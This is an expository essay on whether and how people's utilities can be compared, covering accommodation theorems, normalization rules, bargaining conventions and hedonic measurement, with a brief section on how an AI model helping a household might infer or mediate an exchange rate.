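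A more complicated formula for joint benefit could fix the number. Narens and Luce give the example x + y + x²y², where x and y are the two people's utilities. If Adam and Eve both judged packages by this formula and agreed about everything, they would have to be using each other's true numbers. But the formula's ranking depends on the arbitrary unit of utility. A package worth 3 to Adam and 0 to Eve ties with one worth 1 to each, since both total 3. If we double every utility, the totals become 6 and 20. Nobody's preferences have changed, so we can't use a ranking that depends on this doubling to learn how Adam and Eve really compare.

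Narens and Luce conclude that agreement between people who know each other well does not support a true comparison, because they could just as well have agreed on a different one. This seems right for a couple who have spent years adjusting to each other. Agreement would be better evidence if people who had never influenced one another kept arriving at compatible rates. Narens and Luce doubt that they would, and suggest testing this with groups of three. Their proofs also don't rule out that there is a true rate and that some couples find it. Narens and Skyrms accept that the usual arguments on both sides are deficient. Those who infer comparability from everyday agreement overlook other explanations for that agreement, and those who deny comparability haven't shown that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory could never be extended to allow it.

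### Comparisons that look plainly true

Bykvist and Gustafsson complain that "utility" is too vague a word for a claim this strong. It can mean a feeling or a satisfied preference, the value of either to the person, the value of either from an impartial point of view, or the number that represents any of these. Everyone agrees that the numbers are conventional. The numbers on the sealed thermometers are arbitrary too, but each room still has a temperature, and one room may be warmer than another. To show that there is no fact about who minds the dishes more, one would have to show that the numbers represent nothing that can be compared, not only that the numbers don't determine the answer.

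Bykvist and Gustafsson think that some feelings and desires can plainly be compared between people. If Adam feels pleasure and Eve feels displeasure, then Adam feels more pleasure than Eve. If Adam loves Marmite and Eve hates it, he wants it more than she does. They call these comparisons fixed points, which any measure of people's pleasures or attitudes has to preserve.

Fixed points like these give us a zero that means the same thing for both people, but they do not settle the unit. If we divide all of Eve's feelings by a thousand, her pains are still pains and her pleasures are still pleasures. To compare the sizes of the two people's gains and losses, we also need a way to compare one person's pleasure with the other's.

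Bykvist and Gustafsson think that rough comparisons are enough to show that one person's preference is stronger than another's. Suppose that Adam likes Marmite and is neutral about margarine, while Eve hates Marmite and likes margarine as much as Adam likes Marmite. Eve's preference for margarine over Marmite must then be stronger than Adam's for Marmite over margarine, because she hates the option she likes less, however mildly, while he is only neutral about his. The conventionalist can reject the assumption that the two likings are equal, since this is already a comparison between people. But the argument would also work if Eve liked margarine more than Adam likes Marmite, by any amount, and it is hard to believe that there is never a fact about which of two people likes something more.

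Extreme cases make this even harder to believe. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng compares a person who would be bitten by a harmless ant with another who would be thrown into boiling water. He expects most people to agree that the second person's preference for avoiding their fate is at least a hundred times as strong. He admits that precise comparisons may be difficult in less extreme cases, but not that they are impossible in principle. A conventionalist who rejects every such comparison has to say that we could adopt a rate on which the ant bite is worse without making a mistake, even though we would find that rate appalling.

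### Biology as a common ground

Browning and Veit (2021), in *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?*, read *The Pursuit of Happiness* as making the strong claim that there is no truth about how intense two people's experiences are, whether or not anyone can measure them. They quote its statement that many conventions are possible and "none is truer than another". They find the claim hard to make sense of. Browning and Veit think people's similar bodies and shared evolutionary history could make some comparisons true, and that scientists might one day find out which.

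Schulz examines this argument by comparing feelings with livers. Human livers work in much the same way because a bad liver is dangerous for anyone, and because all humans are closely related. Whatever determines how strongly people want things might be similar across people for the same reasons, but he points out that broad similarity leaves room for large differences. Most leaves on a sugar maple are about four and a half inches wide, but some are three and some are six. A twofold difference like this would matter for Adam and Eve. On the original scale, she loses 6 from the dishes and he loses 3, so if she were half as sensitive as that scale assumes, their losses would be equal.

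Culture complicates the comparison further, because Schulz thinks it plausible that people learn how intensely to want things, partly from stories. A child raised on Stoic lectures may learn to react less strongly than one raised on the biblical story of Jacob, who tore his clothes in grief and refused comfort. In Schulz's simple computer model, people learn both a way of farming and a scale of intensity from their society's founding story. The way of farming affects how many children they have, while the scale has no effect on their success. The scales within a society still grow more alike over the generations, because people learn them along with the farming. In one simulated society they ended up between 70 and 80 out of 100, and in another between 25 and 35.

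Schulz concludes that comparisons may sometimes be possible, mostly within a culture. The model assumes that every family has a scale of intensity, so it can't be used to show that such scales exist. He also concedes that people may learn only how to express their wants, in which case Jacob's descendants might tear more clothes without feeling more grief. If his conclusion is right, though, an AI system that assumes everyone is equally sensitive would be more reliable within one community than across several.

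### Smallest noticeable differences and types of lives

Ng suggests a unit that people might share: the smallest difference in pleasure that a person can notice. Someone may prefer two spoons of sugar in their coffee to 1.9, yet not notice the difference between 2 and 1.95, or between 1.95 and 1.9. In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth took it as a first principle that the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure is equal for everyone. We could then measure Eve's dislike of washing up by counting these steps between washing up and not washing up, and do the same for Adam.

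Ng derives Edgeworth's principle from an assumption about what is good for society. He assumes that in a group with an even number of people, a change is an improvement if at least half of them prefer it and nobody prefers things as they were. Suppose a change makes the first two of four people better off and the last two worse off, each by an amount just too small to notice. Ng argues that this leaves society exactly as well off as before. A second change then makes the first and third better off and the second and fourth worse off, by the same amount. The second and third are back where they started, the first has gained two small steps, and the fourth has lost two. If neither change made society better or worse, a step must count equally whoever gains or loses it.

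This answers part of Robbins's objection, because we can learn from people's choices which differences they notice. *Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) also argues that actual consumer choices contain enough information, at least in principle, to compare utility differences between people. But the result depends on Ng's assumption. A wine taster may notice ten differences between two bottles where a friend notices two, without caring five times as much about which bottle to drink. A conventionalist can accept that these differences are real and say that we still have to decide whether to use them as the unit.

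Bykvist and Gustafsson describe another approach, from the philosopher John Broome, which compares how good different types of lives are. It assumes that a type of life is equally good for whoever lives it. If Adam led Eve's type of life, with her tastes and her loathing of dishes, it would be as good for him as it is for her. We can then rank gambles over types of lives by how good they are and apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's method to that ranking. The gambles resemble Harsanyi's, but their ranking doesn't depend on what Adam or Eve would prefer. If there is a correct ranking, it gives one rate of exchange for everybody, and anyone whose extended preferences imply a different rate is mistaken about how good some life is.

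### What the conventionalist can answer

The conventionalist can reply that the ranking of lives is itself a convention. Bykvist and Gustafsson anticipate this reply and find it radical and unsupported. It would commit a conventionalist about utility to conventionalism about what makes a life good, which is a much bigger claim to defend than one about units of measurement.

Another reply is that "utility" refers only to what people's preferences among gambles reveal. On this definition the unit is arbitrary, and nothing about brains or feelings could change that. But then the claim that the unit is arbitrary has little to do with whether Eve suffers more than Adam, which is what someone deciding between them would want to know.

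A more modest conventionalism avoids most of these objections. It accepts that the facts rule out some rates of exchange, such as one that makes an ant bite worse than boiling water, but holds that they leave more than one rate open. This might be because feelings have no precise size, just as there is no precise number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. None of the arguments for comparability shows that there is an exact rate, and Bykvist and Gustafsson themselves allow that comparisons may be partly conventional.

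How much is left to convention would then depend on how wide the remaining range is. Suppose the evidence showed that the difference between washing up and eating out matters between half and twice as much to Eve as to Adam. With Adam's utilities running from 0 to 10, Eve would lose between 3 and 12 by doing the dishes and Adam would lose 3, so having Adam do them would never be the worse choice. If the range ran from a third to three times, Eve would lose between 2 and 18, and the evidence would no longer be enough to determine who should do them. Adam and Eve would have to agree on a rate within that range, and an AI system acting for both would need the rate they had chosen.

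## How people can agree on a rate for comparing their utilities

If the facts allow more than one exchange rate, Adam and Eve have to choose one, and each starts with a view about what it should be. Adam's tradeoff constant converts Eve's units into his. It equals the range of her utilities divided by the range of his own on his extended scale. Eve's constant for the same conversion may be different.

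Suppose that Adam's constant is 1 and Eve's is 3, and that someone has to walk the dog before breakfast. This would lower Adam's utility by 4 of his units and Eve's by 2 of hers. Adam counts Eve's loss as 2 × 1 = 2, less than his 4, so he thinks she should go. Eve counts her loss as 2 × 3 = 6, more than Adam's 4, so she thinks he should go. They would agree on who should go if both constants were below 2 or both were above 2.

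Narens and Skyrms study what happens if people respond to such disagreements by adjusting their views toward each other's, which they call accommodation. Adam might say he thought Eve hated early mornings, and she might reply that she doesn't enjoy them but they aren't so bad. Each then revises their extended preferences a little. The economist Ken Binmore had earlier treated comparisons between people as conventions that evolve, but in his account people renegotiate their whole social contract from behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know whose position they will occupy. Narens and Skyrms only need the two constants to get closer.

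### How the gap closes

Call the gap between the two constants d. An accommodation function f takes the present gap and gives the next one, and Narens and Skyrms place three conditions on it:

- f is continuous, so its value never jumps as the gap changes smoothly.
- f(d) < d whenever d is greater than 0, so any disagreement gets smaller.
- f(0) = 0, so an agreement lasts.

These conditions imply that the gap goes to zero. The gaps never grow and never fall below zero, so they approach some limit r. Applying f to each gap gives the next gap, so the results also approach r. Because f is continuous, they also approach f(r), which means f(r) = r. The second condition rules this out for any r above zero, so r = 0.

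The constants must also converge to a single number. They do if neither person ever moves their constant past the other's previous one, because each new pair then lies within the range of the previous pair.

For example, suppose that in each round Adam closes 1/8 of the gap and Eve closes 2/8. This leaves 5/8 of it, so f(d) = 5d/8.

| Round | Adam's constant | Eve's constant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
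| Start | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2.19 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.99 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.66 | 1.68 | 0.02 |

Eve always moves twice as far as Adam, so he covers a third of the original gap and she covers two thirds. They meet at 1 + 2/3 = 5/3. If they had closed 1/16 and 2/16 of the gap instead, they would have met in the same place, but later.

Adam and Eve never quite reach 5/3, but they don't have to. After two rounds Eve's constant is still above 2, so they would argue about the dog. After the third round both constants are below 2, and both think Eve should go. Narens and Skyrms note that the process could also stop at some small distance that the couple consider close enough.

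### Gaps that shrink without closing

If f is not continuous, the gap can shrink in every round without approaching zero. Suppose Adam and Eve halve any gap of 1 or less, but remove only half of the part above 1 when the gap is bigger. Then f(d) is d/2 for d up to 1 and (1 + d)/2 for larger d. Starting from 2, the gap falls to 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125, and so on towards 1. Adam and Eve would halve a gap of exactly 1, but theirs always stays above 1.

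Narens and Skyrms remark that they could have required monotonicity instead of continuity, with basically the same argument. A function is monotone here if a bigger gap never leads to a smaller next gap. But the function that got stuck is monotone. It turns gaps of up to 1 into gaps of at most ½, and bigger gaps into gaps of more than 1, and it rises steadily within each range. It also meets the other two conditions, so monotonicity in this sense can't replace continuity. Requiring each round to close at least some fixed share of the gap, however small, does work. If Adam and Eve close at least 1 per cent of the gap every time, less than 1 per cent of the original gap will remain after 500 rounds.

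The theorem also assumes that the next gap depends only on the present one, which isn't true of people who lose patience. If Adam and Eve close a quarter of the gap in the first round, a ninth in the second, a sixteenth in the third and so on, the gap goes from 2 to 1.5, 1.33 and 1.25, and again it never falls below 1. Narens and Skyrms want to allow for people who are stubborn early on and accommodating later, and their theorem does if people become more accommodating as the gap narrows. It doesn't cover people who tire of the subject or who refuse to move at all.

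### What the theorem leaves open

Adam and Eve could agree on any rate between 1 and 3. If Adam covers a share s of the gap, they meet at 1 + 2s. When he covered a third of it, they met at 5/3. Eve's loss then counted as 3.3, less than Adam's 4, so she had to walk the dog. If he had covered three quarters, they would have met at 2.5, Eve's loss would have counted as 5, and Adam would have had to walk the dog. The further either of them moves toward the other's rate, the more often that person has to get up early to walk the dog.

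Narens and Skyrms prove that people who accommodate will agree on a rate, but not which rate they will agree on. Saarinen presents the model as a way to predict which convention people will reach, although he notes that this depends on where they start. Predicting it would also require knowing how far each person moves in each round, which Narens and Skyrms deliberately leave open so that their result covers many kinds of people.

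The agreed rate can also depend on the order of events. Narens and Luce built one specific model of adjustment in which the same experiences led to different agreements when they came in a different order, and they conjectured that this is common. Suppose Adam closes half the gap whenever the couple quarrel about the dog, and Eve closes half of it whenever they quarrel about the heating. If they quarrel about the dog first, Adam moves from 1 to 2, and then Eve moves from 3 to 2.5. If they quarrel about the heating first, Eve moves from 3 to 2, and then Adam moves from 1 to 1.5. Any later agreement will be at 2 or above in the first case and at 2 or below in the second.

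The mathematics is the same whether Adam and Eve think they are correcting their mistakes about each other or realise that they are negotiating. If there is a true rate, nothing in the process steers them towards it. If the true rate were 4, they would still settle somewhere below 3, and they might be just as sure of their answer as a couple who had got it right.

This may not worry Narens and Skyrms, who think it more productive to treat comparisons between people as social contracts than as a means of finding some social optimum. Browning and Veit report that *The Pursuit of Happiness* recommends choosing a rate openly, through deliberation, and that it gives the resulting comparisons "a moral status rather than a factual one". On this view, the comparisons express how people want to treat one another, so the history of an agreement should matter a great deal. If Eve accepted 5/3 because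 she was tired of arguing, the rate reveals little about how she wants Adam to treat her. The theorem can't distinguish her case from one in which they both thought it over and were content.

### Which way the conversion runs

If Adam and Eve split the difference, which sounds like the fairest way to agree, the rate they get depends on whose units they convert. Adam's constant of 1 and Eve's of 3 convert her units into his, and the midpoint is 2. They could equally well convert his units into hers. Adam's constant would then be 1 and Eve's would be 1/3, because she counts one of her units as worth three of his. The midpoint would be 2/3, which is equivalent to converting Eve's units into Adam's at a rate of 1.5 instead of 2.

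At a rate of 2, Eve's loss from walking the dog counts as 4, the same as Adam's, so they might as well toss a coin. At 1.5 it counts as 3, so Eve should go. Neither of them has changed their mind, and in both cases they split the difference equally. The same problem arises if they close the gap gradually. If Adam closes 1/8 of the gap in each round and Eve closes 2/8, they meet at 5/3 when they discuss the ratio one way up and at 9/7, or about 1.29, when they discuss it the other way up. Saarinen's post inverts the ratio defined in Narens and Skyrms. This doesn't affect whether people agree, but it could change the rate they agree on.

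Adam and Eve can avoid the problem by using the geometric mean of their constants, which is √(1 × 3), or about 1.73. In the other direction they get √(1 × 1/3), or about 0.58, and taking the reciprocal gives 1.73 again. This amounts to measuring their disagreement by the ratio of the constants rather than the difference between them. The convergence theorem still holds if d is the difference between the logarithms of the constants.

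None of this makes 1.73 the correct rate. Adam and Eve would still have to decide that their views should count equally, and someone who thinks Eve knows her own feelings best may want to give her view more weight. But the outcome should at least not depend on which of them phrased the question.

### Adding a third person

When a third person joins, agreements made in pairs may contradict each other. In an example from Narens and Skyrms, Adam and Eve have agreed to multiply Eve's utilities by 2 to convert them into Adam's. Susanne then joins them, and she and Adam agree to multiply his utilities by 2 to convert them into hers. Together, these agreements imply that Eve's utilities should be multiplied by 4 to convert them into Susanne's, but Eve and Susanne have separately agreed to multiply them by 3.

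The mismatch can make it impossible to decide who should get something, because whoever gets it, someone else has a better claim. Suppose a spare concert ticket is worth 1 to Eve, 1.9 to Adam and 3.5 to Susanne, each in their own units. Adam and Eve's agreed rate converts Eve's 1 to 2 in Adam's units, more than his 1.9, so she should get the ticket rather than him. Adam and Susanne's rate converts his 1.9 to 3.8 in Susanne's units, more than her 3.5, so he should get it rather than her. Eve and Susanne's rate converts Eve's 1 to 3 in Susanne's units, less than Susanne's 3.5, so Susanne should get it rather than Eve.

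Once all three talk together, they will notice the problem and can fix it. Adam and Eve may be so used to their own rate that nobody wants to change it, in which case the three only have to decide where to put Susanne on the scale Adam and Eve already share. If we multiply her utilities by k to convert them into Adam's, we must multiply them by k/2 to convert them into Eve's. (Narens and Skyrms give 2k, but with the rates they just used it should be k/2.) The rate Susanne agreed with Adam makes k equal to 1/2, and the rate she agreed with Eve makes it 2/3. The three can reach an agreement by repeatedly averaging their opinions, as long as everyone gives everyone's opinion some weight. If they settle on 0.6, Susanne's 3.5 counts as 2.1 on Adam's scale, where Eve's claim counts as 2 and his own as 1.9, so Susanne gets the ticket. If they settle on 0.5, Susanne's claim counts as only 1.75, so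 Eve gets the ticket.

Agreement is harder to reach if all three start with their own opinions about everyone. There are then six views of how Eve compares with Susanne: one from each of the two women, and four indirect ones that go through Adam. An indirect view multiplies the rate between Eve and Adam by the rate between Adam and Susanne, and either member of each pair could supply that pair's rate, which gives four combinations. Narens and Skyrms take the spread between the highest and lowest of the six numbers for every pair, and show that if the people responsible for the extremes keep moving towards the average, all the spreads shrink to zero. The same argument works for any finite number of people.

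Narens and Skyrms expect the main obstacle in a large group to be finding out everyone's constants. Ten people form 45 pairs, but once they agree, nine numbers are enough to place them all on one scale. A group that grows one member at a time has an easier task because each newcomer adds only one number. Large groups may also fail to notice that their rates are inconsistent, or may be happy with a rough convention.

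### Testing for a true rate

Narens and Luce turn this kind of inconsistency into a test. If people have found true comparisons, those comparisons must be consistent. If something means more to Adam than a second thing means to Eve, and the second means more to Eve than a third means to Susanne, then the first must mean more to Adam than the third means to Susanne. Narens and Luce prove that if people also convert one another's utilities by linear rules, the rate from Adam to Susanne must equal the rate from Adam to Eve times the rate from Eve to Susanne, so two of the rates determine the third.

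The test needs three people who have agreed in pairs but have never discussed the matter as a group. Narens and Luce expect the prediction to fail. They compare this to introducing two of our friends who have never met. We know both well and feel sure they will get on, but they often don't.

Nobody seems to have run the test. Narens and Skyrms admit that suitable data are hard to find, and suggest using their model to design experiments that would produce some. If the rates came out as 2, 2 and 3, at least one pair would have the wrong rate, but a right one could still exist. A more informative test would use many groups and compare the size of the mismatches with how much the rates vary from pair to pair. If rates ranged from a tenth to ten and the predictions were usually within 20 per cent, it would be hard to believe that each pair had made up its own rate. Even then, the three people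 in a group might have learned to compare people in the same way because they grew up in the same culture, as the families do in Schulz's model.

### Rules that need no negotiation

People could avoid haggling by calculating each person's unit from that person's preferences. One way is the 0-to-1 rule, which gives everyone the same range. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that giving everyone the same variance instead most plausibly gives them an equal say. Variance measures how widely a person's utilities are spread around their average. We equalise it by dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

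The two rules can give different results. Adam and Eve have four ways to spend an evening, and we count each option equally in the average.

| | Cinema | Walk | Board games | Concert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Eve | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Both people's utilities already run from 0 to 10, so the equal-range rule just adds them up. It picks the walk, which totals 11, over the cinema, which totals 10. The equal-variance rule first divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is about 4.2 for Adam and 5 for Eve. The cinema then scores 2.38 and the walk 2.24, so this rule picks the cinema. Eve rates half the options at the top of her scale and half at the bottom, which gives her the largest standard deviation possible for her range, and the equal-variance rule compensates by shrinking her unit.

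*intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes another rule, which rescales utilities so that the distance between the best outcome and the average one is the same for each person. Before rescaling, that distance is 7.25 for Adam and 5 for Eve, so this rule makes her unit count for more than his, and the walk wins again. Each of these rules treats Adam and Eve alike in a different respect, so people still need a convention for which rule to use.

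Options that nobody chooses also affect the results of these rules. This happened with the equal-range rule when Eve's drains blocked. It happens with the equal-variance rule if a second cinema opens next door and shows the same film. Adam now has two options worth 10, and Eve has another worth 0. His standard deviation rises to about 4.75 and hers falls to about 4.9. The cinema scores 2.11 and the walk 2.25, so they go for a walk, although the new cinema offers them nothing new. We could prevent this by counting the two cinemas as one option, but someone would have to decide which options are the same.

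According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, this weakness is unavoidable. Any rule of this type that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one person dictate the result will sometimes depend on irrelevant options and sometimes reward people who lie about their preferences.

A negotiated rate works better when the list changes. When the drains block, Eve's range becomes two and a half times as wide. Her constant grows by the same factor on both Adam's scale and her own, so if they move in the same proportions as before, they will meet at two and a half times the old rate. But Eve's loss from washing up, measured from 0 to 10, falls from 6 to 2.4. The loss counted as 6 × 5/3 = 10 at the old rate and counts as 2.4 × 25/6 = 10 at the new one, so the blocked drains don't change who should do the dishes.

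Applying such a rule afresh to every decision can also leave everyone worse off. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that if someone is unsure which moral theory is right and weighs the theories by equalising their variances, they can make a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every one of the theories. Similarly, suppose that three friends vote on three proposals, each of which gives 1 to two of them and takes 3 from the other, with a different loser each time. When there are only two options, equalising either ranges or variances makes everyone's preference count the same, however strong it is. Each proposal therefore passes by two to one, and everyone ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. The friends could have avoided this by treating the three proposals as one decision, or by agreeing on a rate beforehand and keeping to it.

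Unlike accommodation, though, a rule doesn't put Eve at a disadvantage for being the more obliging of the two. It could serve as a default for people who can't agree or don't have time to try.

### Conventions learned from repeated bargaining

People may also learn how to divide things without discussing a rate. Vanderschraaf (2018), in *Learning Bargaining Conventions*, studies games in which two people each claim a share of some good. If the claims are compatible, each person gets their share, and otherwise both get nothing. The players learn from experience what to expect of each other. If Eve has nearly always claimed two thirds, Adam does best to claim a third, and if he keeps doing so, she has no reason to change. Many different divisions can become conventions this way. Vanderschraaf prefers this approach to theories that derive a single solution from perfect rationality, because he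 thinks those theories assume people know too much.

He concludes that equal shares of the good and equal gains in utility are the two conventions likely to stand out. When they differ, people tend to settle on equal gains. Hwang, Lim and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*. Their players follow a version of the noisy-choice rule, and equal gains become the long-run norm when the players depart from their best response with an intentional bias. Without that bias, a different division becomes the norm.

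People need a rate for comparing their utilities before they can tell whether their gains are equal. If Adam and Eve share twelve slices of cake, and each slice is worth 1 unit to whoever eats it, they gain equally from six slices each when one of Eve's units counts as one of Adam's. If one of her units counts as two of his, equal gains would give eight slices to Adam and four to Eve. Vanderschraaf notes that Richard Braithwaite and Howard Raiffa both recommended equal gains for the same problem but chose different scales, so they arrived at different divisions.

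Vanderschraaf thinks his results support including comparisons of people's utilities in the theory of fair division. The results suggest that such comparisons are useful to people who have to share things, but they don't show which rate to use, because the players must already have a rate to recognise gains as equal.

Adam and Eve could also agree on a rate and still disagree about how to divide the cake fairly. At a rate of 2, Eve gets twice as much out of each slice as Adam does. Someone who wanted the highest total utility would therefore give her all twelve slices, while someone who wanted equal gains would give her only four, because four slices benefit her as much as the other eight benefit Adam.

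### What an AI system could do

An AI system that helps Adam and Eve at home could try to infer the rate they have already agreed on. If Eve walks the dog, which lowers her utility by 2 and would lower Adam's by 4, their rate is probably below 2. If Adam clears the gutters, which lowers his utility by 3 and would lower Eve's by 2, it is probably above 1.5. These inferences assume that the system knows how much each chore lowers each person's utility, and that Adam and Eve decide by comparing their losses. But Eve may walk the dog because they take turns, or because Adam sulks if she doesn't. The system can check its answer by asking them what they agreed.

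A system could easily adopt a rate without anyone noticing. In the noisy-choice model, a person's choices reveal only the strength of their preference multiplied by how consistently they choose. Suppose Adam picks his favourite of two films 88 per cent of the time and Eve picks hers 73 per cent of the time. A system that assumes they are equally consistent will conclude that Adam's preference is twice as strong as Eve's. If it then picks films to maximise the sum of their utilities, it will pick Adam's favourite whenever they disagree. Yet Eve may care just as much and simply pay less attention when choosing. Assuming equal consistency sets the units for comparing their utilities, though probably few of the people who make the assumption intend it to.

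A system could instead act as a mediator, asking everyone for their constants, pointing out where the rates between pairs are inconsistent, and proposing a compromise. This would remove much of the difficulty that Narens and Skyrms see in large groups, if people answered honestly. But the mediator's formula would affect the outcome. If Adam and Eve start from 1 and 3, a coin toss decides who takes the dog out under the ordinary average in one direction, but Eve has to go under the geometric mean. It would be better for people to choose the formula before they know which chores it would give them. A rate acceptable to everyone in the conversation may also be bad for someone outside it.

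The system might also be a party to the agreement, for example by negotiating on Adam's behalf. Because software doesn't tire, it could hold out longer than a person. If it closed 1 per cent of the gap in each round while Eve closed 25 per cent, it would make only 1/26 of the total concession, and they would agree on a rate of about 1.08. All the conditions of the convergence theorem would hold, even though Eve would have conceded nearly all of the initial gap.

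Narens and Skyrms's approach would be harder to apply to a system that bargained for itself, because it assumes that both parties have utilities and can form preferences about being each other. Eve would have to compare walking the dog as herself with being the system and getting some outcome. Schulz's doubt about imagining other people's lives applies even more strongly here, since Eve has far less in common with a computer program than with Adam.

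## Measuring happiness by its duration and combining it by multiplication

Adam and Eve would not need to agree on a rate if they could combine their happiness in a way that gives the same answer at every rate. Multiplication does this if each person's scale has a real zero. Choices among gambles don't supply one, so Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, look for it in a different kind of utility.

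Hedonic value is how pleasant or painful a stretch of experience is, counting both its intensity and its duration. This is what Bentham meant by utility, and it can differ from what people's choices reveal. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, imagine a man with severe amnesia who has two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. He never remembers the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters, and a system that learned only from his choices could not determine which one to throw away. The hedonimeter, an imaginary machine that Edgeworth described in 1881, would record the intensity of a person's pleasure from moment to moment, and the area under the curve would be the person's total happiness.

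### Time in place of chance

Skyrms and Narens adapt von Neumann and Morgenstern's method by replacing the chance of an outcome with the share of time a person spends at some intensity of pleasure. They treat an episode spent two thirds at intensity A and one third at intensity B like a lottery with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B. Suppose Eve finds an hour's walk exactly as good as an hour made up of 40 minutes of music and 20 minutes of waiting for a bus. If the intensity of music is 9 and that of waiting is 0, the intensity of the walk is ⅔ × 9 + ⅓ × 0 = 6.

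If every episode lasts an hour, this still gives only an interval scale, because adding 10 to every intensity would leave Eve's ranking unchanged. But when episodes differ in length, adding 10 can change the ranking. Suppose Eve prefers one hour at intensity 6 to two hours at intensity 2, which fits the episodes' values of 6 and 4. If we added 10 to both intensities, the values would be 16 and 24, and the two-hour episode would wrongly rank higher.

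Joining two episodes end to end adds their values, just as laying two planks end to end adds their lengths. An episode that lasts no time adds nothing when joined to another, so its value must be 0. An intensity is 0 if spending time at it is exactly as good as that empty episode, and Skyrms and Narens suggest that this point divides pleasure from pain. Only the unit remains arbitrary, so each person's happiness can be measured on a ratio scale.

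Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin had already derived a scale of this kind from three conditions: adding a neutral stretch to an experience leaves its total value unchanged, making any moment more pleasant never makes the whole worse, and replacing part of an experience with a better part makes the whole better. They prove that these conditions hold exactly when we can rank experiences by the area under a curve of momentary pleasure. We may have to adjust the numbers people report before drawing the curve, because the proof assumes only that people can rank moments and recognise the neutral ones.

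### What the measure assumes about people

On this measure the order of the intensities doesn't matter. If Eve's evening has an hour at 8 and an hour at 2, it is worth 10 whichever hour comes first. This may seem wrong, since few people would enjoy a dinner that started with dessert. Skyrms and Narens reply on Bentham's behalf that rearranging the courses changes how pleasant each one is, so the two dinners don't contain the same intensities. Their reply keeps the assumption but makes it hard to test, because we can explain any apparent effect of order as a change in intensity.

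The mathematics also requires that people can compare any two episodes, that their preferences are continuous, and that enough of a milder pleasure can match any greater one. Skyrms and Narens accept a referee's point that these assumptions are all psychologically questionable. The mathematics also implies that a very long life of faint pleasure is worth more than a short life of intense pleasure. They accept this too, and think Bentham would have agreed, since he recommended contemplative pleasures partly because they can last.

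A more serious difficulty is that people often ignore duration when they look back on an experience. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one. Patients' overall ratings of a colonoscopy also barely correlated with how long it lasted, and depended mostly on the average of the worst moment and the end.

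If Skyrms and Narens took people's preferences from choices like these, adding pain could raise the measured value of an episode. But people rarely make this mistake when they see two records of pain side by side, and they agree that duration matters when someone points it out. Kahneman and colleagues therefore treat the area under the curve as a standard for judging experiences correctly. A designer who wanted to use this standard would need reports made during the experience, or comparisons that state how long each experience lasts.

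Someone also has to decide that the sum of these moments is what counts. Read (2024) argues in *Back to Kahneman* that we can rarely be confident of this for anything shorter than a whole life. A guest at a party may report how much she is enjoying it and leave out her worry about a medical test. An episode can also change the rest of someone's life. Read had a painful colonoscopy as a student, and remembering it still makes him double up. We could count such memories as later episodes, but then a system estimating how a procedure would affect a patient's happiness would have to predict the memories as well.

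### Why products survive a change of units

Suppose these problems can be solved for two people, Peter and Paul, who have to choose between options A and B. This is Skyrms and Narens's example, with the sums added for comparison.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Peter | 5 | 4 |
| Paul | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 7 | 7 |
| Product | 10 | 12 |
| Sum with Peter's scale multiplied by 100 | 502 | 403 |
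| Product with Peter's scale multiplied by 100 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

As with Adam and Eve's dishes, the comparison of sums depends on the unit. The product is larger for B in both cases, because the factor of 100 multiplies both products and cancels out. Comparing products requires a real zero, though. If we could subtract 3 from Peter's numbers, the products would be 2 × 2 = 4 for A and 1 × 3 = 3 for B, reversing the result.

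Nebel notes in *Extensive measurement in social choice* that, when everyone's happiness is positive, multiplication is the only rule that ignores people's units, treats people impartially and always prefers an outcome that is better for everyone. Suppose one outcome gives Adam 2 and Eve 9, and another gives Adam 6 and Eve 3. If we halve Adam's numbers and divide Eve's by three, the first outcome becomes 1 and 3, and the second becomes 3 and 1. These differ only in who gets which number, so an impartial rule must rank them equally. A rule that ignores units must then rank the original outcomes equally too, as multiplication does, because both have a product of 18.

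In *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, Weymark and Tsui (1997) describe how, without impartiality, a continuous rule can raise each person's utility to a different power before multiplying. Squaring Adam's numbers, for example, would make a given percentage change in his happiness count twice as much as the same change in Eve's. Adam and Eve can reject this without knowing how their feelings compare, but they do have to decide that neither of them should count for more.

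Multiplication still trades one person's gain against another's loss, but in proportion to their happiness. When Peter and Paul move from A to B, Paul's happiness rises by half and Peter's falls by a fifth, so the product rises by a fifth (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). For small changes, this means counting each gain or loss as a share of the person's total. If Adam's total is 50 and Eve's is 40, one of her units counts for about as much as 50/40 = 1.25 of his. The tradeoff constant therefore follows from the totals and adjusts whenever we change the units. Like the rules that equalise ranges or variances, multiplication replaces negotiation with a formula that people have to accept.

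Whether to accept the product rule depends on whether it ignores a real fact. The rule would lead to exactly the same decisions if Eve felt everything a thousand times more strongly than Adam. Skyrms and Narens don't consider this a flaw, because they hold that the units correspond to nothing in reality. Ignoring such differences also avoids the problem of the utility monster, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary creature that gets so much pleasure from everything that maximising the sum would mean giving it whatever it wants. But Browning and Veit point out that the case for multiplying would be weaker if we had a principled way to compare people's units.

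Kahneman and colleagues report some evidence that people share a scale. Doctors' ratings of how much discomfort their colonoscopy patients felt correlated at 0.67 with the patients' own ratings. But this doesn't answer Jevons, since a patient who felt everything more strongly could still show and rate pain as everyone else does.

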